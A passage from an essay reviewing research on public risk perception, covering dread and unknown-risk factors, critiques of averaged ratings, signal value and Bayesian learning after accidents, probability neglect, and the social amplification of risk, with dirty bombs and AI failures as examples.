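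|---|---|---|---|
| Causes dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Could kill many at once | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Control | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.14 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For dread and perceived risk, that share is 46% when researchers compare averages across hazards and about 4% when they compare people on a typical hazard. Knowing which of two neighbours dreads pesticides more therefore doesn't help much in predicting which of them will call pesticides riskier.

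Years before Sjöberg's critique, Slovic and colleagues had expected correlations between individuals to be low, because people make mistakes and some avoid the ends of a scale while others use them freely. Also, if everybody dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some people rate it as riskier than others do, even if dread is the reason they all rate its risk as high. Slovic and colleagues pointed to a survey that found many of the same relationships among 367 people chosen because they were likely to disagree, from Sierra Club members to nuclear engineers.

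Most critics stopped averaging people's ratings, but they also changed the question from why nuclear power seems riskier than cycling to why one person fears nuclear power more than another does. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) tested the two changes separately with a survey in Santiago, Chile, and found that each reduced the explained variation by about the same amount. So averaging does inflate the fit, but some of the drop that critics reported came from changing the question. A follow-up abstract, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), argues that the classic factors explain individuals' risk judgments better than researchers had thought.

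A smaller British study, *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"* (Marris, Langford and colleagues, 1997), surveyed 131 residents of Norwich. People disagreed about how risky a hazard was and what qualities it had. At the individual level, some of the strong relationships between qualities disappeared, but most of the relationships between qualities and perceived risk remained. One exception was how well the people exposed to a hazard understood it, which had a more complicated relationship to perceived risk.

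I think the averages are good enough for a government that wants to know which hazards will bring the most demands for regulation. They are much less useful for estimating how many workers will refuse to return to a contaminated district, because that depends on how widely people differ, which averaging hides.

The usual questions also don't specify who is at risk. Sjöberg found that people generally rate a risk to others as higher than the same risk to themselves, and that when a question specifies neither, they seem to answer about others. Someone may therefore call a reopened district dangerous and still go to work there. The difference between the two ratings tends to be large for risks people feel they control, such as smoking, and small for nuclear power.

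### Researchers choose the qualities

People can only rate the qualities that a questionnaire asks about. Sjöberg thought the standard list missed an important one, which he called tampering with nature. Someone might object to a technology because it seems unnatural, even if it is neither new nor likely to kill many people at once. In some of his data, this quality accounted for much of what researchers had attributed to dread.

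Sjöberg (2004), in *Explaining Individual Risk Perception*, analysed answers from 2,523 people in municipalities that were debating whether to accept nuclear waste. Newness explained very little of the variation. Four other factors explained about 65% of it: fear of radiation, attitude to nuclear power, the severity of the consequences, and a general tendency to rate every risk as high or low. Trust and tampering with nature explained some of the variation in a simpler model.

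The jump from 20% to 65% is less informative than it looks, because attitude to nuclear power and fear of radiation are very close to fear of nuclear waste. Knowing that people who dislike nuclear power also worry about its waste doesn't explain why they worry. Sjöberg rejected this objection as misleading.

Researchers get different maps of risk when they ask about hazards in other ways. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged how similar pairs of hazards were, without being given a list of qualities to consider. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its ratings on the standard list were very different from theirs. In another study, people described the dangers of industrial sites in their own words, and nobody mentioned future generations, although people had expressed that concern when asked about it in questionnaires. Slovic and colleagues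 concluded that there was "no universal cognitive map" of risk.

The factors' labels can also mislead. In the 2013 study, hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor seemed less risky once dread was held constant. But that factor also included being unlikely to kill, so food colouring scored near the top and handguns near the bottom. The low chance of death, rather than unfamiliarity, may have lowered the risk ratings. When Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed all nine qualities separately, newer hazards seemed riskier.

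The wording matters even more for a disaster with few deaths, because several of the nine questions are explicitly about death and none covers lost money or services. An AI failure that stopped card payments for a week could do enormous damage and still get low scores on the questions about killing many people and being fatal. But people might give AI high scores if they were thinking of the worst thing it could do. To interpret the ratings, researchers would need to know which kind of failure people had in mind.

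### Feelings, trust and worldviews

None of these ratings show that dread makes people judge a hazard as risky. People may instead dread a hazard because they already think it is dangerous, which Sjöberg thought more likely. A general feeling about nuclear power could also shape both the dread and the risk ratings.

Researchers who favour this last explanation use the word "affect" for a quick sense that something is good or bad. They think people who like a technology tend to see it as both safe and useful, and people who dislike it see it as both dangerous and useless. The evidence from these studies is mixed. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship between perceived risk and benefit across the 30 hazards, but averaging could easily hide people who do link the two. One analysis that Slovic and colleagues cite looked at individuals and found a group who saw beneficial activities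 as safe and risky ones as useless.

Slovic and colleagues suggested an experiment that would help separate cause from effect, using invented hazards that differ in one quality at a time. For example, two descriptions might be identical except that one hazard is new. If people rated the new one as riskier, newness would be the cause, at least for hazards described on paper. However, some combinations of qualities never occur in reality, and people may struggle to judge them.

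Another rival explanation is that people would accept a risk experts call small if they trusted those experts. Sjöberg found that in most studies trust explained only about 10% of the variation in perceived risk. In two Swedish communities that voted against further studies for a nuclear waste site, some residents trusted the industry and the authorities but still did not want the waste. He came to think that distrust of officials mattered less than distrust of science, by which he meant the belief that science doesn't, as he pointed out, have all the answers.

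The distinction matters for a dirty bomb because a radiation meter can reassure residents who trust the science, but would do little to reassure those who doubt that scientists understand what a low dose does over 30 years. An abstract of Sjöberg's later critique, *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, concludes that officials need to both take people's concerns seriously and build good relations with them.

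In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that psychologists were ignoring the social processes that lead a society to fear some dangers and overlook others. According to their cultural theory, people worry about hazards that fit the values and needs of their group, so someone who distrusts big business might be quicker to see a reactor as dangerous. Sjöberg thought surveys gave the theory very weak support, and found that New Age beliefs were considerably better predictors. These results count against using the theory to predict how individuals will answer, but they are weaker evidence against its broader claim about how societies come to fear particular dangers. Testing that claim would require comparisons between societies or over long periods.

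### The Basel Risk Norms

The early studies used few hazards and small groups of people. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced a much larger data set, the Basel Risk Norms, which covers 1,004 possible sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. In it, 1,506 people judged how risky these sources were, and another 2,360 rated them on the nine standard qualities.

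Hussain and colleagues again found a dread-like factor, which correlated closely with perceived risk (0.82). The unknown factor was much less clear. The second factor explained barely more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth, and newness and lack of knowledge were at least as closely related to the first factor as to the second. They concluded that splitting risk perception into dread and unknown may be too simple. The earlier studies compared only 30 hazards, which could easily have made the division look neater than it was.

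They also tested whether a computer could predict the risk ratings without using the nine qualities. They used embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. Some embeddings came from huge collections of text, and another came from a project in which people named the first words that came to mind in response to a cue.

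The researchers tested each method by predicting ratings for risks left out when fitting the model. The nine qualities explained 81.8% of the variation in ratings, word associations 74.9%, and the best text embedding 71.9%. Text and associations together explained 79.4%, about as much as the nine qualities alone. Adding associations to the nine qualities raised the figure to 91.0%.

The psychologists' nine ratings capture most of what makes one risk seem worse than another, but not all of it. Further analysis suggested that a word's emotional tone and how common the word is also matter. The ratings accounted for much of the effect of emotional tone but almost none of the effect of word frequency.

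These results do not answer Sjöberg's objection, because the models predict average ratings. The embeddings also don't show whether frightening language causes fear, since people may use such language about hazards they already fear. The risks are mostly single words, and a rating of "radiation" doesn't distinguish a hospital scan from an explosion in a city centre, or show what people would do after either.

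### When control separates from dread

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Risk Research*, used surveys of Americans about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each to test whether the two factors apply to particular hazards. For all four hazards, dread, catastrophic impact and fatal consequences belonged to one factor, and being unknown to the public and to scientists belonged to another. But for two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

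Control and choice had also shifted between the two factors in earlier studies. In the 1978 study, they belonged mainly to what researchers later called unknown risk. When researchers used a longer list of 18 qualities, both became part of dread. In 2013, control was part of dread, but choice was split almost equally between the two factors. The four hazards in the 2026 study are all medical, and the researchers compared people's answers about one hazard at a time, so some difference from earlier results is unsurprising. Even so, dread seems to consist mainly of the feeling itself and the prospect of many deaths, with control and choice less consistently part of it.

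This weakens the argument that people will dread AI as they dread radiation because they have little choice about or control over either. People can feel they have no control over something without dreading it, as many do with the electricity grid. Researchers have to ask people directly whether they dread AI.

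## Why the death toll is a poor guide to public reaction

Ratings of dread and unfamiliarity describe how people see a type of hazard, such as nuclear power. After an accident, a government needs to know how people will react to that particular event, and the number of deaths is the obvious place to start.

Analysts who wanted to put a figure on an accident's social cost often used a formula like this one:

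social cost = N^α

The harm of an accident can be scored as N^α, where N is the number of deaths and α (alpha) sets how much extra weight a large accident gets. If α is 1, an accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 100 accidents that kill one person each. If α is 2, it is as bad as 10,000 single-death accidents. A common view was that α should be above 1, because one big disaster seems to shock people more than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents.

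Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued against basing policy on any formula of this kind, whatever the value of α. They thought an accident's effect on society depends largely on what it suggests about the future. An accident that does little direct harm, like the one at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, can have enormous consequences if it convinces people that more and worse accidents are likely.

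### The 1984 studies

In one of their studies, people chose between a safety rule that would prevent a large accident and one that would prevent smaller accidents. Fewer than 30% chose to prevent the large accident when they knew how large it would be, but about 43% did when its size was uncertain. Even then, most people didn't choose that rule, which fits poorly with the view that large accidents deserve extra weight. But uncertainty made the large accident more worrying, and a formula that contains only the number of deaths doesn't account for that.

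In another study, 21 women rated ten invented accidents on seven-point scales. A contained reactor meltdown that killed one person scored 6.1 for how much it would worry them, while a meteorite that killed 4,000 people scored 2.5. No positive value of α can reproduce this result, because any formula that treats more deaths as worse must rank the meteorite above the meltdown.

The likely explanation is that the two events differ in what the researchers called signal value. A meteorite strike is a freak event, so people learn almost nothing from it about the chance of another. A meltdown suggests that the engineers have misjudged something, and that the next one might not stay inside the plant.

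Worry about the future is only part of the harm an accident does to society, though. The meteorite scores low for worry, but it would still leave thousands of bereaved families.

The third study connected signal value to the two dimensions from the psychometric research. The researchers asked 78 students to rate accidents involving 30 hazards. Signal value had a correlation of 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the two combined. These figures fit together neatly if dread and unknown risk are unrelated to each other, because the squares of the two correlations then add up:

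0.58² + 0.71² = 0.34 + 0.50 = 0.84, and √0.84 = 0.92

Dread and unfamiliarity together account for about 84% of the variation in signal value across hazards, with unfamiliarity accounting for more of it than dread. By contrast, perceived risk and the demand for regulation usually follow dread more closely. People may dread a dam and want strict rules for it, yet learn little from a collapse because they already know how dams fail.

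The evidence has some large gaps. The samples were small (21 women and 78 students), and the correlations again compare averages, not individuals. Among accidents with the same number of deaths, signal value also had a correlation of 0.94 with how serious the students thought an accident was. Because the death toll didn't vary, this result can't show that signal value matters more than deaths.

An accident with low signal value can still produce strong demands for action. One of the ten accidents in the women's study, a collision between two jumbo jets, had low signal value but scored 6.5 for the effort that people thought society should make to prevent another. The number of deaths may have raised that score. So may the fact that airlines and air traffic controllers can do something about collisions, whereas nobody could do much about meteorites.

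So the studies are good evidence against using deaths alone, and weak evidence for leaving deaths out.

### Theme parks, terrorism and an earthquake

Burns and Slovic later varied the number of casualties directly. They gave students at a university in San Diego County different versions of a disaster at a local theme park, with 0, 15 or 495 casualties. The disaster was either an accident or terrorism, and either an explosion or a release of an infectious disease. The versions also differed in the victims, the motive and whether negligence or suicide was involved. The students then said how risky the situation seemed and what they would do, such as avoiding public places.

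Terrorism and the type of harm had the most influence on the answers. The number of casualties made little difference after the researchers controlled for the other factors.

*The Diffusion of Fear* (Burns and Slovic, 2008) used these findings in a simulation. Burns and Slovic chose to give casualties a small weight, so the results are not separate evidence that the death toll has little effect on public reaction.

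The effect may be weak partly because each student read only one version. It's hard to judge how bad 15 casualties are with nothing to compare them to, and a student who saw all the versions side by side would probably react more strongly to 495. But reading a single version is a more realistic test of public reaction, because the public also hears about disasters one at a time.

In a 2020 experiment, 684 online participants each read about a biological or radiological attack that killed between 20 and 50,000 people. Ratings of the attack's severity rose with the logarithm of the death toll, so going from 20 deaths to 200 added about as much as going from 5,000 to 50,000. But ratings of fear and anger didn't depend significantly on the death toll.

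The comparison closest to the subject of dirty bombs comes from the research on Los Angeles. Burns describes how a nationwide panel read about two disasters:

| | Dirty bomb | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 180 | 195 |
| Property damage | Little | Some, with many months of rebuilding |
| Authorities declare the area safe | After 30 days | After 30 days |

The earthquake killed slightly more people and did slightly more physical damage, but the dirty bomb caused much more concern and made people much more reluctant to visit Los Angeles or do business there.

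This is strong evidence that people respond to more than the damage, but it doesn't show what else they respond to. The dirty bomb differs from the earthquake in at least three ways. Somebody set it off on purpose, it involved radiation, and no American city had experienced one before. People may also have doubted that officials could make a contaminated district safe in 30 days, and so thought it less safe than the earthquake area.

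A third scenario, from Burns's 2009 slides, could help to separate these explanations. In it, terrorists release chlorine in downtown Los Angeles, which is a deliberate attack without radiation. If people feared it as much as the dirty bomb, intent would be the better explanation, but if they feared it only as much as the earthquake, the better explanation would be radiation.

Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken*, an essay on terrorism by the same researcher, gives two reasons why terrorism alarms people for longer than other disasters do. Terrorists intend the harm, and there is no natural point at which officials can declare the danger over. Both reasons fit the idea of signal value, because an attack shows that there are people who want to kill, know how to, and may still be at large. An earthquake may warn of aftershocks, but not of a threat like that.

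John, Burns and colleagues (2018) extended this kind of experiment to cyberattacks. In *Modeling public responses to soft-target transportation terror*, they asked 430 people to read about one of three attacks on transport, so that they could compare a cyberattack on ground transport with a conventional one. All three had an attacker behind them, so they are closer to the misuse of an AI system than to an AI system that fails by itself.

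### How much one accident can teach

A strong reaction to an accident with few deaths can be reasonable if the accident reveals enough about future harm.

Suppose a new technology has just come into use, and people are unsure how well its operators control it. There are two possibilities:

- It is well controlled, and will have one serious accident in 1,000 years on average. People think this is 95% likely.
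- It is badly controlled, and will have one in 20 years. People think this is 5% likely.

Before the first accident, people should expect 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345 accidents a year, or about one every 290 years.

Then there is an accident in the first year. That had a chance of about 1 in 20 if the technology is badly controlled, and 1 in 1,000 if it is well controlled, so the accident is 50 times as likely in the bad case. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

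odds of bad control = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 50 = 2.63

Odds of 2.63 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 72%. The expected number of accidents per year is now 0.28 × 0.001 + 0.72 × 0.05, or about 0.0365. That rate is about one accident every 27 years, more than ten times the earlier rate.

This calculation doesn't include the number of deaths, so an accident that killed nobody would justify the same tenfold increase if it were equally good evidence of bad control.

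The calculation also explains why accidents with familiar technologies have low signal value. If a railway has had 100 serious crashes in 100 years, people know the crash rate fairly well. One more crash barely changes their estimate, even if it kills far more people than the accident with the new technology.

People who begin with different beliefs should react very differently to the same accident:

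| Chance of bad control, before | Chance of bad control, after | Expected accidents per 1,000 years, before and after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 25.5 → 49.0 | 1.9 times |
| 5% | 72% | 3.5 → 36.5 | 10.6 times |
| 0.5% | 20% | 1.2 → 10.8 | 8.7 times |
| 0.05% | 2.4% | 1.0 → 2.2 | 2.1 times |

After an accident, an engineer who was almost certain that the technology was safe doubles their estimate of the risk, and may find the public hysterical. Someone who was 95% confident in the operators raises their estimate tenfold. Both have used the evidence correctly, but they disagree because they trusted the operators to different degrees, and the accident alone can't settle who was right. People who already expected the worst also have little left to learn, so those who were fairly confident but not certain probably change their minds the most.

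A good objection is that an accident can also carry reassuring information. In the contained meltdown, the reactor failed but the containment worked. Suppose people had thought it equally likely that the containment fails in 1% of accidents or in 50% of them. The chance of it failing in the next accident would then be 25.5%, falling to about 17% after it has held once. The expected number of accidents that escape the plant therefore rises about sevenfold instead of tenfold. That is still a large increase, but people who notice only the meltdown will overestimate it.

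A single success is weak evidence that the containment works, because even bad containment would probably have held about half the time. The accident was strong evidence of danger, because accidents should have been very rare. If accidents are frequent and the safeguards keep working, the reassuring evidence builds up and may come to outweigh the evidence of danger.

### Probability neglect

People may also react strongly because they pay too little attention to how likely a bad outcome is. Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that people make this mistake when the outcome arouses strong emotions and they concentrate on the outcome itself.

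The clearest demonstration that Sunstein cites is an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answers were:

| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
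| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing money as to avoid a 1% chance. They would pay only 1.4 times as much when the outcome was a shock. If avoiding a 99% chance of a shock is worth $10, then avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about ten cents.

Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker results. Eighty-three law students in Chicago said how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that it was cancer, while others read a gruesome description of how the cancer destroys the body. These were the average amounts:

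| Risk | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

A tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. Sunstein predicted this pattern but acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant.

The difference also depends on measuring the increase in percentages. In dollars, the payment rose about as much with the plain description ($123) as with the gruesome one ($108). And the students chose from a list of amounts that stopped at "$800 or more", so anyone who would pay $100 for the smaller risk could not give ten times as much for the larger one. The experiment is better evidence that people respond weakly to small probabilities in general than that emotion weakens their response.

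Other research in Sunstein's essay supports that more modest conclusion. In one study, people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Few people, frightened or not, have any sense of what such numbers mean.

The evidence most relevant to dirty bombs compares nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas that can collect in houses. Peter Sandman and colleagues told people that the two carried the same risk, but those who read about nuclear waste felt a much greater threat and were much more inclined to act than those who read about radon. The difference was almost as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times as high. After the researchers explained how the risk compared with normal levels, the difference was still nearly as large as the effect of a 2,000-fold increase. People who read about nuclear waste also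 responded the same way to risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

Sunstein treats this as neglect of probability, but people could also have reacted this way because they didn't fully believe the numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the experts are badly wrong about nuclear waste and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, or 10 in a million. If the experts say the risk is 1 in a million, this person's estimate is about 11 in a million. If they say it is 1 in 100,000, the estimate is about 20 in a million. A tenfold difference in the official figure therefore changes this person's estimate less than twofold, without any error in reasoning.

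Distrust is a less convincing explanation for the electric shock results, because participants had little reason to doubt the odds the experimenters gave them. So probability neglect is probably real, but it is hard to say how much of the reaction to a nuclear accident it explains.

### Error or reasonable caution?

Slovic and others have defended the public on different grounds. They think ordinary people care about things that experts leave out when they count deaths, such as whether people chose the risk and who bears it. Sunstein calls this "rival rationality" and accepts some of it. He agrees, for example, that a risk that falls mainly on poor people may deserve special attention. But he thinks probability neglect is a large part of why people worry far more than experts do about nuclear power or terrorism. Sunstein and Zeckhauser later warned in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*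 (2010) that people exaggerate the benefits of precautions against fearsome risks, and that this leads to harmful overreaction.

Sunstein also makes an exception for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases, it may be sensible to focus on the worst case and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A technology that has just had its first serious accident is often close to that situation. People in the example above knew that the accident rate was either one in 1,000 years or one in 20, but in reality they might have no idea what the rate is.

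The same person can both learn from an accident and overreact to it. In the example, they would be right to think the risk has risen tenfold but wrong to treat another accident as practically certain, because the chance of one in the next year is still below 4%. Whether that is low enough to keep using the technology depends on how bad an accident could be and what people would lose by giving it up.

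High ratings for worry, like those for the contained meltdown, may exaggerate how far people ignore probability when they make decisions. Sunstein describes a study of risky investments in which the chance of a loss affected how much people would pay but had little effect on how worried they felt.

How a reaction fades could offer another clue. *Modeling the Dynamics of Risk Perception and Fear*, by Burns, Slovic and Salazar, found that many Americans thought public sporting events were risky after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which killed three people. Perceived risk fell markedly over the next three months.

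Three quiet months alone don't justify much of a fall. In the invented example, they would reduce the odds of bad control by only about 1%. But within days the police had killed one of the two bombers and arrested the other, which was much better evidence that no further attacks were coming. People may have calmed down because they learned this or because the memory became less vivid, and the surveys can't show which.

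These explanations lead to different advice for officials. If people are learning from an accident, the best way to calm them is to find out what went wrong, fix it and show them the evidence. If they are ignoring probability, telling them that another accident is unlikely may not help. Sunstein cites research in which discussing a small risk made people more concerned, even when most of the discussion was reassuring, and suggests that officials might do better to change the subject. President George W. Bush did something like this after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by presenting flying as patriotic instead of telling people how unlikely another hijacking was.

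Even a mistaken fear is unpleasant and makes people waste money on precautions. Sunstein therefore thinks a government may be justified in regulating a tiny risk if reassurance fails, as long as the rule reduces fear enough to justify its cost.

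## How alarm spreads, fades or fails to appear

Few people witness a disaster. Most hear about it from the news or from someone they know, so how frightened they are depends partly on what other people choose to pass on. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, proposed a framework to explain how this can turn a minor accident into a national scare, or leave a serious danger almost unnoticed. It has roughly five steps:

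1. An accident happens, or someone reports a danger.
2. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends pass on some of the information and drop the rest. The framework's term for each of them is an amplification station.
3. People work out what the news means. They consider what it reveals about future accidents (its signal value) and compare their views with those of friends and colleagues.
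4. They act, for example by avoiding a product, protesting or demanding new rules.
5. Their actions have ripple effects, which other people hear about, and the process can begin again.

Information is likely to cause the most alarm when there is a lot of it, experts dispute it, it is dramatic, and it brings frightening images to mind. During the Three Mile Island accident, for instance, people heard that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days.

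Ripple effects can hurt firms that did nothing wrong. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption then fell by more than 25%, regardless of producer. The response to an accident can also add to the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation.

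### Dangers that cause little alarm

The same process can reduce alarm, an effect researchers call attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues gave examples of serious hazards that the public took little interest in: indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxin (a potent carcinogen) in peanut butter.

Radon is the most useful comparison with a dirty bomb because it is also radioactive and invisible, and it causes lung cancer. But it seeps into houses one at a time, so there is no accident for journalists to report and no picture of a disaster. Nobody released it, either, and a hazard's indirect effects often depend on whether people can blame someone, which probably helps explain why radon causes so little outrage.

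Some attenuation is necessary, since nobody could worry about every hazard they meet in a day. It becomes harmful when people neglect easy precautions, such as wearing a seat belt.

Officials can also suppress alarm. *Public opinion communication mechanism of public health emergencies in Weibo* describes the first weeks of COVID-19 on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. News of an unknown pneumonia in Wuhan was a popular search there at the end of December 2019. The city announced that there was no apparent transmission between people, and on 1 January an announcement on Weibo accused eight people of spreading untrue information. Most people thought the risk was lower than it was. (The comparison relies on hindsight, as nobody knew the true risk at the time.)

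The same hazard can cause too much alarm about one source of exposure and too little about another. In 1984 Americans were worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, so the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes when it assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide. Although the agency knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, the public heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not the risk from air.

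Alarm may also arrive late. *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World*, a survey on radon in Spain, notes that people once associated nuclear energy with growth and prosperity.

### Fear in a city of one million

Burns and Slovic turned the framework into a simulation of a city of one million adults. They compared an anthrax attack, a bomb and an accidental propane explosion at a theme park, each killing 500 people. The simulation classed every adult as unconcerned, concerned or fearful.

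News and conversation make unconcerned people concerned and concerned people fearful. At the height of the crisis, each person talks to up to ten others a day. Concerned people lose interest after about 15 days on average, but fearful people calm down only when neighbours, churches, health workers and officials help them.

Fear spreads and fades through feedback loops. It leads to more investigation and coverage, which frighten more people. But it also prompts the community to help, and conversation dies down as people run out of others to tell.

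The amount of investigation drives the television coverage and much of the fear. It grows each day by:

(0.10 × casualties + 0.85 × risk signal + 0.05 × fear) × unused resources ÷ delay

Each of the three items in brackets runs from 0 to 1, and the risk signal stands for the event's signal value. The casualty item reaches its maximum at 100 deaths, so 500 deaths count no more than 100.

| | Anthrax | Bomb | Propane |
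|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Risk signal | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Length of investigation | 60 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Total in brackets, before fear spreads | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.355 |
| Fearful after two months | 44% | 24% | 20% |

The ranking in the last row partly follows from the inputs. Burns and Slovic chose the weights, and they set the signal scores using their theme park survey and conversations with emergency workers. With these numbers, an anthrax attack that killed nobody would still score 0.85, more than twice as much as a propane explosion that killed 500. Burns and Slovic acknowledge that many of the relationships are based on "reasonable but subjective judgments".

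The slow decline in perceived risk is also an assumption. People are assumed to take about three hours to raise their estimate of the risk when the investigation seems much more intense than that estimate would warrant, but about a week to lower it when the investigation seems much less intense.

The bomb's signal score is close to that of anthrax, but two months later its fear level is much closer to that of propane. Fear peaks at about the same level for the bomb and anthrax, then fades faster for the bomb, largely because investigators finish sooner. This suggests that how long an event stays unexplained may matter more than how alarming it looks at first. However, a long investigation counts as a sign of danger in the model, but a thorough one might reassure some people.

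The speed of community help had an even larger effect. With a delay of one day, 20% of the city was still afraid of anthrax after two months, compared with 44% for three days and 62% for five. The word "delay" is slightly misleading, because it sets how fast help works throughout the crisis and not when it begins. When perceived risk is at its highest, the number of people who calm down each day is:

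(fearful people − 100,000) ÷ delay

If 600,000 people are afraid, 500,000 a day calm down with a one-day delay, and 100,000 a day with a five-day delay. Help always works in this model, and the delay changes only how quickly. Help also stops once 100,000 people are still afraid, because Burns and Slovic thought it unrealistic to aim for less than 10% of the population. The community therefore never tries to remove half of the fear that remains after the propane explosion.

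Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 44% of Americans described themselves as very or somewhat afraid, the same share as in the anthrax simulation. This seems to support the model, but the two measures of fear may differ, and the match depends on choosing a delay of three days. The simulation also leaves out trust in officials, which could affect how frightened people are and whether they follow advice.

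### Why the framework is hard to test

When they proposed the framework, Kasperson and colleagues said that only time would show whether it could lead to a theory that predicts public responses. A 2001 report for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the framework did not capture the complexity of risk issues in the UK and would need new concepts to have predictive power.

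The word "amplification" is also a problem because it implies an original level of risk to compare with. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* discusses the sociologist Arie Rip's question of whether researchers who use the word are describing a miscalculation or making a value judgement. The framework's creators rejected the distinction between true and distorted risk, but calling the public's response to smoking "attenuated" seems to require a standard for how large the response should be. Without such a standard, a researcher can call any large reaction "amplification" after the fact.

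*Social amplification of risk*, an early analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that amplification substantially shaped the events' social and economic effects and varied systematically with the kind of hazard. This offers some hope of predicting amplification, although forecasting the next event is harder than finding a pattern in past ones.

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) avoided having to define the true risk by following one message from person to person. The first participant in each of 15 chains read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial agent, and discussed them with the second. The second then talked to the third, and so on for up to ten people.

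The facts mostly disappeared. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which three reached the end, all distorted. Negative statements survived better than positive ones, and people who thought triclosan was riskier tended to pass on more of the bad news. Listeners moved a little less than halfway towards the tone of what they heard:

new view = old view + 0.45 × (tone of message − old view)

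On a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous), someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message with a tone of 0.8 would move 45% of the way towards the message, ending at 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.58.

When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated longer chains, small random changes built up, so even a neutral message passed among neutral people could end up strongly positive or strongly negative. This may be one reason why alarm is so difficult to predict. Even if the framework correctly describes how alarm spreads, two identical accidents could cause different amounts of it. But real people hear from many sources at once, which might correct some of the errors in a single chain.

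Social media let researchers observe more of the process, with mixed results:

- **Vaccines in Peru:** *Social Media Sentiment about COVID-19 Vaccination Predicts Vaccine Acceptance* found that the tone of social media predicted whether users accepted vaccination the next day. This is a real prediction, but only one day ahead, and it doesn't prove that the posts changed anyone's mind.
- **Radiation after Fukushima:** A doctoral thesis analysed Twitter posts about radiation after the 2011 nuclear accident in Japan. At first, government messages were 5.7% of the distinct messages in the sample but 14% of the reposts. Their share of reposts then fell to 7.4% for a few days, while messages expressing doubt increased, and later recovered to 13.4%. The same users could spread official information one week and doubts about it the next.
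- **Privacy on X:** *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) used the framework to explain how complaints about new terms of service on X, formerly Twitter, grew into a crisis across the platform. It counts users, communities and X itself as amplifiers. That is a reasonable description, but if everyone involved can amplify a risk, it's hard to think of a result that would contradict the framework.

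### Trust and explanation

People might be less afraid if they trusted the officials in charge. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) tested this in three experiments using invented news stories about chemical hazards in New Jersey. The size of the effect differed between experiments.

In the first, an evasive official made little difference to how serious people thought the risk was. In the second, one version of the story had an open official and calm residents, and the other had a secretive official and furious residents. The average rating on a six-point scale rose from 2.65 in the calm version to 4.96 in the furious one, and the share who said they would be frightened rose from 3% to 40%.

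The technical information in the two versions differed slightly, although the researchers described it as identical. The open official handed out a list of the chemicals, while the secretive one refused to name them because "you probably wouldn't understand them anyway", and that story added that their exact composition was still unknown. Readers had good reason to think the second situation might be more dangerous.

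The third experiment, with 595 residents, used a more realistic contrast between good and bad behaviour by the agency. Bad behaviour raised perceived risk by only 0.76 points on a scale from 3 to 18 and had no significant effect on whether people would spend $500 to test their water. Extra technical detail had no effect, and even making the spill about 100,000 times as serious had no significant effect on the main measure of perceived risk. Behaving well probably helps an agency, but less than the second experiment suggests.

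In *The Impact of Communication Materials on Public Responses* (2013), Rogers, Amlôt and Rubin tested a leaflet that explained what radiation is, how people are exposed to it and what the authorities would do. Small groups in and around London watched mock news of a dirty bomb attack, and some received the leaflet partway through. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how credible the official advice was and how likely they were to follow it.

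| | Without leaflet (two sets of groups) | With leaflet |
|---|---|---|
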